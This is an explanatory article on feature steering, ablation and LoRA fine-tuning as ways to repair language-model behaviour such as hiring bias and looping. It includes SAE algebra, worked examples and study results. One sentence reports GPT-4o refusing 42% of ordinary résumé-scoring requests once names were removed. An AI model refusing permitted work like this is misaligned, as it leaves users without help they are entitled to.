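# Feature steering and ablation as alternatives to fine-tuning for fixing model behaviour

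## Two ways to fix a model's behaviour

Feature steering and feature ablation change how a large language model behaves without retraining it. A language model is a network with billions of numerical weights, which its developer sets by training it on text. When the model misbehaves, developers usually train it further, which changes many of those weights at once. Steering and ablation keep the weights fixed and change the numbers that the network computes as it runs, along a direction that researchers have matched to a recognisable concept. Lower cost is part of the appeal, but proponents mainly claim that a developer can understand such a fix far better than a change to millions of weights.

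Hiring bias is one example of faulty model behaviour. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) showed language models the same résumé under different names and pronouns and asked whether to interview the candidate. The name made almost no difference when the prompt was short and included an instruction against discrimination. But when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as text about the company's culture from its careers page or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured women over men and Black candidates over white candidates, and were generally smaller for gender than for race. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example,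 reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic details changed, but its explanations never mentioned race or gender.

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, found the same tendency in Japanese. They took 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, varied only the given name, and had five models score each candidate from 1 to 10. Candidates with female names scored 0.162 points higher on average, a small gap but a significant one in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Telling the models to disregard name and gender barely reduced the gap. Removing the name nearly eliminated it, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests. Karvonen and Marks also found that a college affiliation on an anonymised résumé was enough to bring racial bias back.

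That leaves changing the model itself. Anyone with access to the weights can do so with a fine-tuning patch or with a feature edit.

### The fine-tuning patch

Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the wanted behaviour. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates how to adjust each weight slightly to make the wanted answers more likely, then updates all the weights at once. A patch for the hiring fault might use pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's gender and have the same verdict. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes training objectives meant to keep a model's task-relevant behaviour similar when only the demographic wording of a prompt changes. Standard reward models and reinforcement learning do not enforce this.

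Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory and computation, so developers often use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. A model stores most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA freezes a matrix W and adds a correction, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of B and the height of A), the correction needs only 65,536. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), a study of models trained on debiased text, uses LoRA, citing performance close to that of full fine-tuning for much less computation. The researchers also trained a comparison model on the original text. Earlier studies lacked this comparison, so any improvement they found could have come from the extra training itself rather than the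 debiased text.

Mahesh (2025), in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, used a small amount of fine-tuning to correct stereotyped wording, such as calling nurses nurturing and engineers assertive. Mahesh wanted every description of a worker to contain at least one word of each kind, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on 750 example sentences. LoRA adjusted 6.8 million numbers, or 0.08% of the model's 8 billion, and the run took about three hours on one graphics card. Afterwards, 99.87% of the model's sentences met the condition. The test was narrow, because it counted the same twenty words that the templates used to produce the training sentences.

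When Mahesh instead trained the same model on 750 pairs of better and worse sentences, it met the condition only about 4.5% of the time. It is hard to see how anyone could have told the good patch from the bad one by reading 6.8 million numbers, without running the model and checking its output.

### What a feature is

A feature edit changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each input. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers for each one. Each layer reads this vector, computes an update and adds it to the vector before the next layer reads it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe it as a direct path from input to output. This makes it a convenient place to intervene, because a change at a middle layer reaches every later layer.

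A neuron is a single unit with a single activation, but most neurons in large language models seem to respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time, which would otherwise be the obvious approach. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that reacts to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Turning that neuron down to fix a fault with names might well damage the model's handling of dates.

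The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and collaborators studied this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand completely. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active together, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, eventually all five, with some interference between them. This interference does little harm because rare features are seldom active at the same time. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, the learned directions need not line up with individual neurons, so one neuron can respond to several concepts.

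Feature edits also assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents each meaningful concept as a direction in its activation space. If this is true, a developer can make a concept more or less present by moving the activations along its direction. Jørgensen and Hansen note that some researchers contest the hypothesis.

If concepts are overlapping directions, someone has to find them, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a popular tool for the job. An SAE is a separate two-layer network, trained on the activations of the model under study. Its first layer, the encoder, takes an activation vector x and computes a number fᵢ(x) for every feature i, replacing negative results with zero. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

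x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation, meaning how strongly it is present. The SAE is trained without a list of concepts to look for, by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖, where x̂ is the reconstructed vector and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity, so the SAE has to represent each vector with a few directions from a very large dictionary.

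The AI company Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). It trained three SAEs on the residual stream at the model's middle layer, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token. Few features simply duplicated a neuron, since for 82% of those sampled, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. But the dictionary was far from complete. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third that editing features could not change, and roughly 65% of the largest SAE's features never activated over ten million tokens.

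An SAE's features are numbered directions without names. To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a language model what they have in common. They can then check the label by having a model predict the feature's activations on new text, or grade how well the label fits. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about a thousand activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 to 3. Strong activations nearly always fitted the label, and weak ones fitted less well. It was much harder to measure whether a feature activates on all the text that its label covers. A label also describes only what activates the feature. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), a later study of features related to social bias, points out that there is no inherent reason why this should match what the feature does to the output.

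Once a feature has a label, editing it is simple. While the model runs, the developer's code adds to the feature's contribution, clamps its activation to a fixed value, or ablates the feature, which removes its contribution.

Karvonen and Marks repaired the hiring fault with a closely related method that doesn't use an SAE. They averaged the model's activations over texts about one group, subtracted the average for the other group, and used the difference to build a direction for gender or race. They then shifted every activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. The interview gaps fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1. The result is impressive because the directions came from short synthetic scenarios and still worked on real résumés, which suggests that the models represent gender in much the same way across quite different texts.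 However, this method requires someone to know what to look for and have labelled examples of it, whereas an SAE in principle provides a whole dictionary of features at once.

### Golden Gate Claude and the case for feature edits

Much of the enthusiasm for using features to repair models dates from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature they found responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they clamped this feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Turning up a feature for errors in code made the model produce an error message for a correct program. Turning up a feature for addition made it treat a function that multiplies 1 by 2 as one that adds them, and give the answer 3.

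Anthropic then put the bridge version online for 24 hours. The announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, includes sample responses. When asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with fine-tuning, which it described as using extra data to make a new black box that tweaks the old one.

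The demonstration showed that a single feature, chosen by its label, could change behaviour in the direction the label suggested. It was less clear that the change was precise. The bridge turned up in replies to most questions, even when it was irrelevant, which would have been of little use to a developer who wanted a model to mention San Francisco slightly more often. The examples were also hand-picked, and Anthropic's bias study a few months later tested whether the effect held up in measurements.

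Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, made the fullest commercial case for feature steering. Its November 2024 post, *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, argues that fine-tuning requires a curated dataset, money and expertise, and that the model often learns spurious correlations from the data, which are extremely difficult to track down. According to Goodfire, changing a feature needs no data and is as easy as trying a new prompt. A developer can gradually turn up a feature for conciseness to shorten the replies, or set it differently for each of ten groups of customers. Developers can also attach conditions, such as making a support chatbot more generous with discounts when it detects anger in a customer's messages.

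Goodfire concedes in its post that developers should fine-tune a model to add new knowledge, because steering can only draw on what the model already contains. The post is a sales pitch with a chart of response lengths and some customer impressions, but no controlled comparison. By February 2026 the company had deprecated its SAE demo and API.

Proponents of feature edits promise a change that is named, adjustable and reversible. A developer can switch off a clamp and get the original model back exactly, because the weights never changed. LoRA also leaves the original matrix W intact, so a developer who keeps B and A in a separate file can remove the correction, or halve it to weaken the patch. However, nothing in BA carries a label such as "gender of the candidate", so the case for feature edits depends mostly on how useful that label is.

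### Four tests of understanding

Whether a fix is easier to understand is really four questions, and a method could do well on one and badly on the next.

Developers may not be able to predict an edit's effect before making it. In *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers ablated features one at a time and measured the change in bias on SHADES, a multilingual collection of stereotypes. Some ablations lowered bias and others raised it. The outcome also depended heavily on the family of SAEs, with one producing by far the strongest reduction and two others almost none. Someone who ablates a feature labelled as the gender of a job candidate presumably expects interview rates for men and women to converge, but they may not. Fine-tuning is not very predictable either, as Mahesh's two patches show.

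A feature edit leaves a short, exact record of the intervention: the feature, the layer and the value it was held at. What that record means is only as reliable as the feature's label. A LoRA patch can also be recorded exactly, but the record runs to millions of numbers. Testing the model's behaviour doesn't settle what a patch changed either. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction that tracks how expert a person appears to be. Steering along it raised the share of candidates that Gemma-2-2B would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and steering against it cut the share to 24.8%. They report that demographic details shift the activations along this direction even where the model's answers show no disparity. The evidence for gender and race is weak, since one of the paper's captions reports no significant differences between those groups. If the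 general point holds, though, a patch could close the interview gap on every test and leave the underlying association in place.

Either kind of fix can also change behaviour the developer wanted to keep. A model should ignore gender when it screens a résumé, but consider it when someone asks about the symptoms of a heart attack, which can differ between men and women. Neither fix is limited to the intended cases by default, since a clamp acts on every prompt unless the developer adds a condition, and new weights take part in every computation. Karvonen and Marks checked for side effects. In the plain setting, where there was little bias to remove, overall acceptance rates moved by at most 1.8 percentage points, and scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. Checks like these can catch broad damage, but a model could pass them and still give worse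 answers about heart attacks.

The answers to these questions may change when a model needs many fixes at once. Superposition gives some reason for concern, because edits along overlapping directions interfere with each other. Suppose two features have directions of unit length with a cosine similarity of 0.1. An edit that adds 50 units along one also moves the activations by 5 units along the other, which an earlier fix may be holding steady. Fine-tuning has a similar problem, since each new round of training can change weights that earlier rounds set. Karvonen and Marks neutralised two directions at once, race and gender, but a company that maintains a model for a year or two might want dozens of such fixes at the same time.

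## How a feature is clamped, added or ablated

Clamping produced Golden Gate Claude, and the other feature edits are easiest to explain as variations on it. It uses both halves of the SAE at one chosen layer. For short, write zᵢ for fᵢ(x), the activation of feature i. The encoder computes it as:

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here wᵢ holds the encoder's weights for that feature, cᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The decoder outputs x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ, and the reconstruction error is e = x − x̂.

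To clamp feature i to a value a, the code goes through four steps at each token. Jørgensen and Hansen set them out, following Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet:

1. Encode x to get all the activations, and compute the error e.
2. Replace zᵢ with a, leaving every other activation alone.
3. Decode the altered activations into a new vector.
4. Add e back and pass the result to the next layer.

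Without the last step, the model would continue from the SAE's approximation of its activations, so its behaviour could change even if a equalled zᵢ.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this procedure to Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They then took a feature that was active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail and clamped it to 10 or 12. The refusal rate on the unsafe prompts in Wild Guard rose from 58% to 91% at 10 and to 96% at 12, but the model also got worse at unrelated tasks.

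Most of the procedure cancels out on paper. Replacing zᵢ with a changes the decoder's output from x̂ to x̂ + (a − zᵢ)dᵢ. Adding e, which is x − x̂, gives:

x′ = x + (a − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping a feature moves the activations along a single direction, by the difference between the feature's chosen and current values. The other features and the reconstruction error cancel out, so a poor reconstruction does no damage by itself.

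The sign of a − zᵢ depends on the input. With a clamp of 5, the edit adds 4 units of dᵢ where the feature's activation is 1, and subtracts 3 units where it is 8. Clamping a politeness feature to a moderate value could therefore make the politest passages less polite. Anthropic avoided this with the Golden Gate Bridge feature by clamping it far above its maximum activation. A sparse feature is at exactly zero on most tokens, and there the clamp adds a·dᵢ.

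### A worked example with two features

A two-dimensional example shows why changing one feature can disturb another. Let x = (2, 1), and suppose the SAE has two features with unit-length directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. Both features have an activation of 1 and the decoder's constant b is zero, so the reconstruction is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8) and the error is (0.4, 0.2).

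Clamping feature 1 to 5 makes the decoder output (5, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (5.6, 0.8), and adding the error gives (6, 1). The short formula gives the same result, (2, 1) + (5 − 1)(1, 0) = (6, 1).

Suppose a later layer measures feature 2 by taking the dot product of the residual stream with d₂. The edit did not target feature 2, but it more than doubles this measurement, from 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 to 6 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 4.4. The increase of 2.4 is the 4 units added along d₁ times the cosine similarity of 0.6.

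Real dictionaries contain many pairs of features with much smaller overlaps, but even a slight overlap can shift a readout noticeably when the steering strength is large. Jørgensen and Hansen, for example, tried clamp values from 100 to 575 on Google's Gemma 2 9B. Whether the shift matters depends on how later layers read the stream. A layer that measured feature 2 along (0, 1) instead of d₂ would get 1 both before and after the edit, because (0, 1) is at right angles to d₁. A trained model may well have learned some readouts that avoid interference this way, but it can't have one for every pair of features when there are more features than dimensions.

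The overlap also affects ablation, a word people use for two different operations. Setting z₁ to zero subtracts (1, 0) and leaves (1, 1). Projecting d₁ out of the activations, which means computing x − (x · d₁)d₁, leaves (0, 1). The results differ because the original vector has a component of 2 along d₁, of which 1 comes from feature 1, 0.6 from feature 2 and 0.4 from the reconstruction error. Setting z₁ to zero removes only feature 1's share, so a later layer that reads along d₁ still receives half the original signal. Projection removes the whole component, which also shrinks feature 2's contribution from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

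A developer who needs to ensure that no component along a direction reaches later layers should project it out, though setting the feature's activation to zero disturbs other information less. Karvonen and Marks used a method similar to projection to correct hiring bias, but they set the component to the midpoint between the two groups instead of to zero. That seems wise, since zero need not correspond to a candidate of unspecified gender.

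### Addition, clamping and their variants

The simplest edit adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction at every token, without using the encoder. The table compares this edit with the alternatives on the input from the worked example and on a second input, (9, 1), where feature 1 has an activation of 8 and everything else is the same.

| Edit to feature 1 | Formula | x = (2, 1), z₁ = 1 | x = (9, 1), z₁ = 8 |
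|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | x + 4d₁ | (6, 1) | (13, 1) |
| Clamp to 5 | x + (5 − z₁)d₁ | (6, 1) | (6, 1) |
| Minimum clamp at 5 | x + max(0, 5 − z₁)d₁ | (6, 1) | (9, 1) |
| Set to zero | x − z₁d₁ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Clamp to −2 | x + (−2 − z₁)d₁ | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Project out d₁ | x − (x · d₁)d₁ | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Adding a fixed amount to a politeness feature preserves the difference in its activation between a slightly polite text and an extremely polite one. An ordinary clamp removes that difference by setting the feature to the same value for both. A minimum clamp raises a feature only where it is below a chosen value, which suits a developer who wants, for example, at least a certain amount of caution in every reply.

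Clamping a feature to a negative value goes further than ablation, which sets its activation to zero. A ReLU encoder never produces a negative activation, and the feature's label describes texts where the activation is positive, so the label is not a reliable way to predict the effect of clamping the feature to −2. Some attempts to make a model forget a subject use negative values anyway.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) report in an appendix to *AXBENCH* that clamping did worse on average than addition. Their benchmark steers Gemma 2 models towards 500 concepts and has a language model judge whether each reply contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. They used addition in the main runs, where SAE steering scored well below prompting and fine-tuning. They set the size of the added vector to a steering factor times the feature's maximum activation, which puts features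 with very different ranges on a common scale.

The loss of information shown in the table may be part of the reason, but the choice of feature probably matters more than the formula. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features they had selected with labelled data and got scores close to LoRA's on the same benchmark.

A developer also has to choose which layers to edit. A change at one layer carries through to later ones, so additions at several layers accumulate. Adding 4 units at each of three layers, for example, adds 12 in total. Clamps accumulate less if each layer has its own SAE with a matching feature, because the feature's value at a later layer already includes what the earlier clamp added, and the later clamp only makes up the difference. Ablating a feature at a single layer may not be enough, since later layers can recompute the concept from other information and add it back.

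The choice of tokens also matters. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp at every token, including the special one that marks the start of the text. Editing only the reply's tokens would leave the prompt's activations unchanged, and the model could still use them through attention, which lets the computation at one token draw on earlier tokens. That would be a weakness in a fix for hiring bias, because the candidate's name is in the prompt. Editing only the reply may be enough to change the tone, and it wouldn't affect how the model processes the user's question.

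### How different is this from changing the weights?

Some feature edits have exactly the same effect as a small change to the model's weights, even though the edits themselves leave the weights alone, which is supposed to be their main difference from fine-tuning.

Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to adding a bias to a layer. A layer multiplies its internal activations h by a matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream x. Many networks also add a constant vector, called a bias. Steering by αdᵢ at every token changes x + Wh to x + Wh + αdᵢ, which is what the layer would compute with a bias of αdᵢ. A developer could save that bias with the model and delete the steering code, and users could not tell the difference.

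Projection also has an exact equivalent. If d has length 1, replace W with

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

Removing the part of each column of W that lies along d stops the layer from writing in that direction. Making the same edit to every other matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream, including the token embedding table, ensures that the stream never has a component along d. This has the same effect as projecting out d at every layer.

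An SAE clamp is harder to absorb because the size of its push depends on the input. Split its formula into x + adᵢ − zᵢdᵢ. The term adᵢ is a bias. The term −zᵢdᵢ is what one extra neuron would contribute, with input weights wᵢ, constant cᵢ and output weights −dᵢ. So no fixed bias will do the job, but a slightly larger network would. (Some SAEs keep only the k largest activations at each token. A single neuron can't imitate these, because each activation depends on all the others.)

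The same term links clamping to LoRA. Where the feature is active, zᵢ is wᵢ · x + cᵢ. If the next operation multiplies the stream by a matrix W, the clamp changes Wx into (W − Wdᵢwᵢᵀ)x plus a constant. The correction −Wdᵢwᵢᵀ is a column times a row, which is the form of a rank-1 LoRA patch. Where the feature is inactive, the clamp adds only a constant. A clamp therefore acts like a rank-1 LoRA patch that applies only when the feature is active. This leaves out the normalisation step that most models apply before each layer, but the main idea still holds.

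Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Anatomy of Alignment* for editing many features at once. They train a small network to set how far each feature is pushed at each token, and show that its corrections are equivalent to LoRA updates that vary with the input. The rank of the update depends on how many features the network is steering at that token, on average 95 in Gemma 2 2B. They also note that the corrections depend only on the activations at one layer, which is a limit because two different computations that produce the same vector there must get the same correction.

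*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of fine-tuning's effect steering can reproduce. It analyses the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one token at a time. The MLP multiplies its input h by two matrices, combines the results into a hidden vector m, and multiplies m by an output matrix. If W is either of the first two matrices, steering that shifts h by Δh changes the product Wh by WΔh, and fine-tuning that changes W by ΔW changes it by (ΔW)h. For small changes, the formulas for steering and fine-tuning match term by term, except that fine-tuning can also alter the output matrix, which adds a term in m. To supply that term, steering has to be applied after the MLP rather than before it.

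One paper concludes that the best place to steer is after the whole layer has added its output to the residual stream. Trained steering at that point came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, on average across tasks and models, while training 0.04% as many parameters.

They also find that the two methods change a layer's output differently. Suppose a layer turns x into x + F(x). Fine-tuning the output matrix can rescale F(x), giving something like x + 2F(x), but leaves x unchanged. Steering after the layer acts on the sum, giving something like 2x + 2F(x), and can't easily change the two parts separately. Training both methods together allows any mixture of x and F(x), and this beat either method alone by up to 3.8%.

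None of this shows that a single labelled feature can match fine-tuning. Adila and colleagues steer with a trained function of the entire activation vector, which has no labels and is about as hard to interpret as LoRA. Methods with similar algebra can also give different results. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show the opposite, then subtracts one weight change from the other to get a direction in weight space. Adding or removing that direction often generalised further than activation steering, and gave stronger control on unfamiliar inputs before the model's general ability suffered.

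### Two repairs of a looping model

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens when it reasons at length before answering. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, gave the model 500 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500, with a limit of 4,096 tokens each. It finished its reasoning on only one or two of them, and its accuracy was 15.4%. Researchers have now repaired this fault in several ways.

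Syed then fine-tuned the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients, out of the model's 873 million, on the model's own correct answers to other problems. Accuracy rose to 41.0% in one run of the test and 44.8% in another. About 64% of the chosen weights were in only four matrix columns, each of which multiplies an internal activation that hardly varies from token to token. If an activation is nearly always μ, changing its column by Δ adds nearly the same vector, μΔ, every time. Qwen's layers have no bias terms, so the training apparently created one indirectly.

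To check, Syed trained only those four columns, worked out the constant vectors they implied for the first three layers, and added these vectors to the untouched model. On 96 problems, the steered model scored 45.8%, the fine-tuned one 42.7% and the original 11.5%. This is good evidence that a fine-tuning patch can effectively be a steering vector, but it covers only part of the first patch. The 510 weights outside the four columns worked better on their own than the 888 inside them, and Syed did not test whether they act in the same way. The vectors' placement also mattered, since adding all three at the first layer gave an accuracy of only about 21%.

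In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve Qwen's mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The paper presents this as a new kind of programming, in which language models read and write the weights of neural networks natively.

Honnibal (2026) soon objected to that description in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, noting that Astra had identified what some tiny networks do from their weights alone but had not fixed Qwen that way. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems.

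Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, used the published logs to reconstruct the edit. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It averaged Qwen's activations over each kind and took the difference, which gave a direction u for looping. It then changed columns of the MLP output matrices in layers 15 and 19, replacing each column w with

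w − α(u · w)u

At α = 1, this edit applies the projection described above to the weights. When Astra applied it to every column in the two layers, accuracy on its practice problems rose from about 9% to 33%. At α = 3, accuracy reached 48%, compared with 12.5% for a random direction. Astra's final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns per layer and reached 55%. At that strength, a column that used to write one unit along u writes −5 units, so it pushes the model away from looping.

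Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, concluded that the edit is a special case of activation steering, because it pushes the activations along a fixed direction by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. The algebra supports this conclusion, since the edit only adds a multiple of u to the residual stream at each token. Syed measured that multiple and found that the edited columns write 40% to 56% more along u when the model is looping than when it finishes normally. In this respect the edit is closer to a clamp than to a constant addition, though it has no threshold and its direction came from eight short texts instead of an SAE.

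Recognising the edit as steering made it easy to improve. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for the right columns and strengths with an optimisation that takes a couple of minutes, and matched its accuracy while changing an eighth as many weights. Wang and colleagues got better results by training the part that sets the steering strength. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better steering direction than Qwen's real answers.

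A weight edit can be as easy to read as a feature edit. Astra's edit changed 131,072 weights, but a direction, a strength and a list of columns describe nearly all of it. An ordinary LoRA patch is therefore hard to read more because its directions lack labels than because it changes many weights.

The Qwen repairs also show that two fixes can conflict even when they barely overlap. The vectors written by the four main columns in Syed's patch are almost at right angles to u. But when Syed added the patch to Astra's edit, accuracy fell from 52.1% to 47.6% under Astra's test conditions, which had a limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra's edit works by letting the model think for a long time, with a median answer of 23,000 tokens, while Syed's patch makes it stop early. A larger version of Syed's patch, applied at half strength, raised the combined score to 62.2%, well above what either fix achieved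 alone.

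## Choosing the feature, and how steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Astra found its looping direction by comparing short texts it had written for the purpose. A developer who uses an SAE instead has to pick a feature from a dictionary of 16,000 or more, usually by searching the labels. Those labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and which texts activate it depends on its encoder weights wᵢ. Steering moves the activations along the decoder direction dᵢ, and the result depends on what later layers do with that direction. An accurate label can therefore be a poor guide to what steering will do.

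In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) steered Gemma 2 2B with a layer 8 feature that activates on the word "primary". When they turned the feature up moderately and gave the model the opening "She saw a", it wrote about a teacher. When they turned it up further, the model repeated "school" over and over. It behaved as if it had just read "primary", so it produced the words that tend to come next. A layer 22 feature for hair worked as a developer would hope, and the model described a girl whose hair was a mess.

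### What a feature detects and what it does

Arad and colleagues measure these two roles separately, with an input score and an output score. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most directly. The researchers find these tokens with a technique called the logit lens, in which they normalise the direction and multiply it by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token.

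The input score measures how well the list matches the text that activates the feature. The researchers took up to 100 sentences per feature from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features and their labels. The score is the fraction of sentences in which the token with the highest activation is on the list. The "primary" feature scores 0.82 and the hair feature scores 0.

For the output score, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and turned the feature up strongly. They then found the listed token that ranked highest among the model's predictions for the next word. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

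P = (1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the value of P without steering. The hair feature scores 0.81 and the "primary" feature 0.000005. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the first factor is above 0.99 for any token in the top 2,000, and in practice the score is little more than the token's probability. It takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics card. At that rate, scoring a dictionary of 16,384 features would take a little over a day.

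Few features have both high input scores and high output scores. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. The few features that scored high on both were not especially useful for steering. One of them had "contact" at the top of its list, but turning it up made the model write about lenses.

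Excluding features with low output scores improved steering. The researchers counted how many of a feature's 20 listed tokens appeared in a 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Excluding the same number of features at random did not help. Keeping only features from later layers gave about 0.8, so depth alone does not explain the improvement. But the test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that the output score is based on.

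Relying on a list of tokens is also a limitation when the goal is to repair behaviour. A feature that made a model treat male and female candidates alike might not promote any particular word, in which case a filter based on the output score would discard it.

### Coffee, coffins and Cyrillic

Some labels are wrong even about what activates the feature. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) repeated Anthropic's demonstrations on Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model, using a public set of SAEs. A layer-18 feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" did well. It responded to texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee.

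A feature at layer 29 has almost the same label, "references to coffee", but it activates on the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". The researchers suppressed it and had the model complete a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The original model wrote "coffin" and the steered one wrote "casket". Ablating this feature to stop a model recommending coffee would also change how it describes funerals.

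Ronge and colleagues found several other faulty labels. A "Morocco" feature activated on "morsel" and "morals", and one labelled as exposure to hazards also responded to exposure in photography. A feature supposedly about climate change was active on 97% of all tokens. The labels also gave little help in choosing between similar features. Layer 18 has five features with coffee in their labels, and the researchers picked ten phrases to suit each one. For three of the five sets, a different feature responded more strongly than the one with the matching label.

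These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common bad labels are. The SAEs may also be part of the problem, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer the same model well with SAEs from the same family. Still, a developer who relied on the labels alone would have had no warning.

Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers and had little effect in late ones, which seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' finding that output features are concentrated in later layers. The results may differ because the two groups looked at different kinds of effect. When Ronge and colleagues amplified a layer-17 feature for regret and sadness, the model wrote a melancholy story in response to an opening about the best thing that ever happened to it. Many different words can express sadness, so a score based on 20 tokens could easily miss this effect.

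A feature's label can also be accurate in one language but not in another. Serbian is a convenient test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing the words. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that responded to the same content in English and Russian and had labels describing that content.

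At layer 53, these features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 25.6% of the Serbian sentences in Latin letters and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. A feature labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the Cyrillic one. The gap between English and Serbian is somewhat inflated because Karne chose features that already worked in English and Russian, but that can't explain the gap between the two scripts. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most often in training.

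Karne did not steer with these features, but the result suggests that ablating a feature could work in English and fail in Serbian, because setting a feature's activation to zero does nothing where it is already zero. Adding a fixed vector would still have an effect there. Hiring bias appears in Japanese as well as in English, so a developer would have to test an ablation in every language the product supports.

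### AxBench

Examples like these can't show whether steering is better or worse than the alternatives. AxBench, a benchmark Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares the methods on the same task, working a given concept into replies to ordinary instructions. It covers two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts come from Neuronpedia's labels, so each one has an SAE feature that supposedly matches it.

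A judge model gives each reply a rating of 0, 1 or 2 for the concept (c), the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

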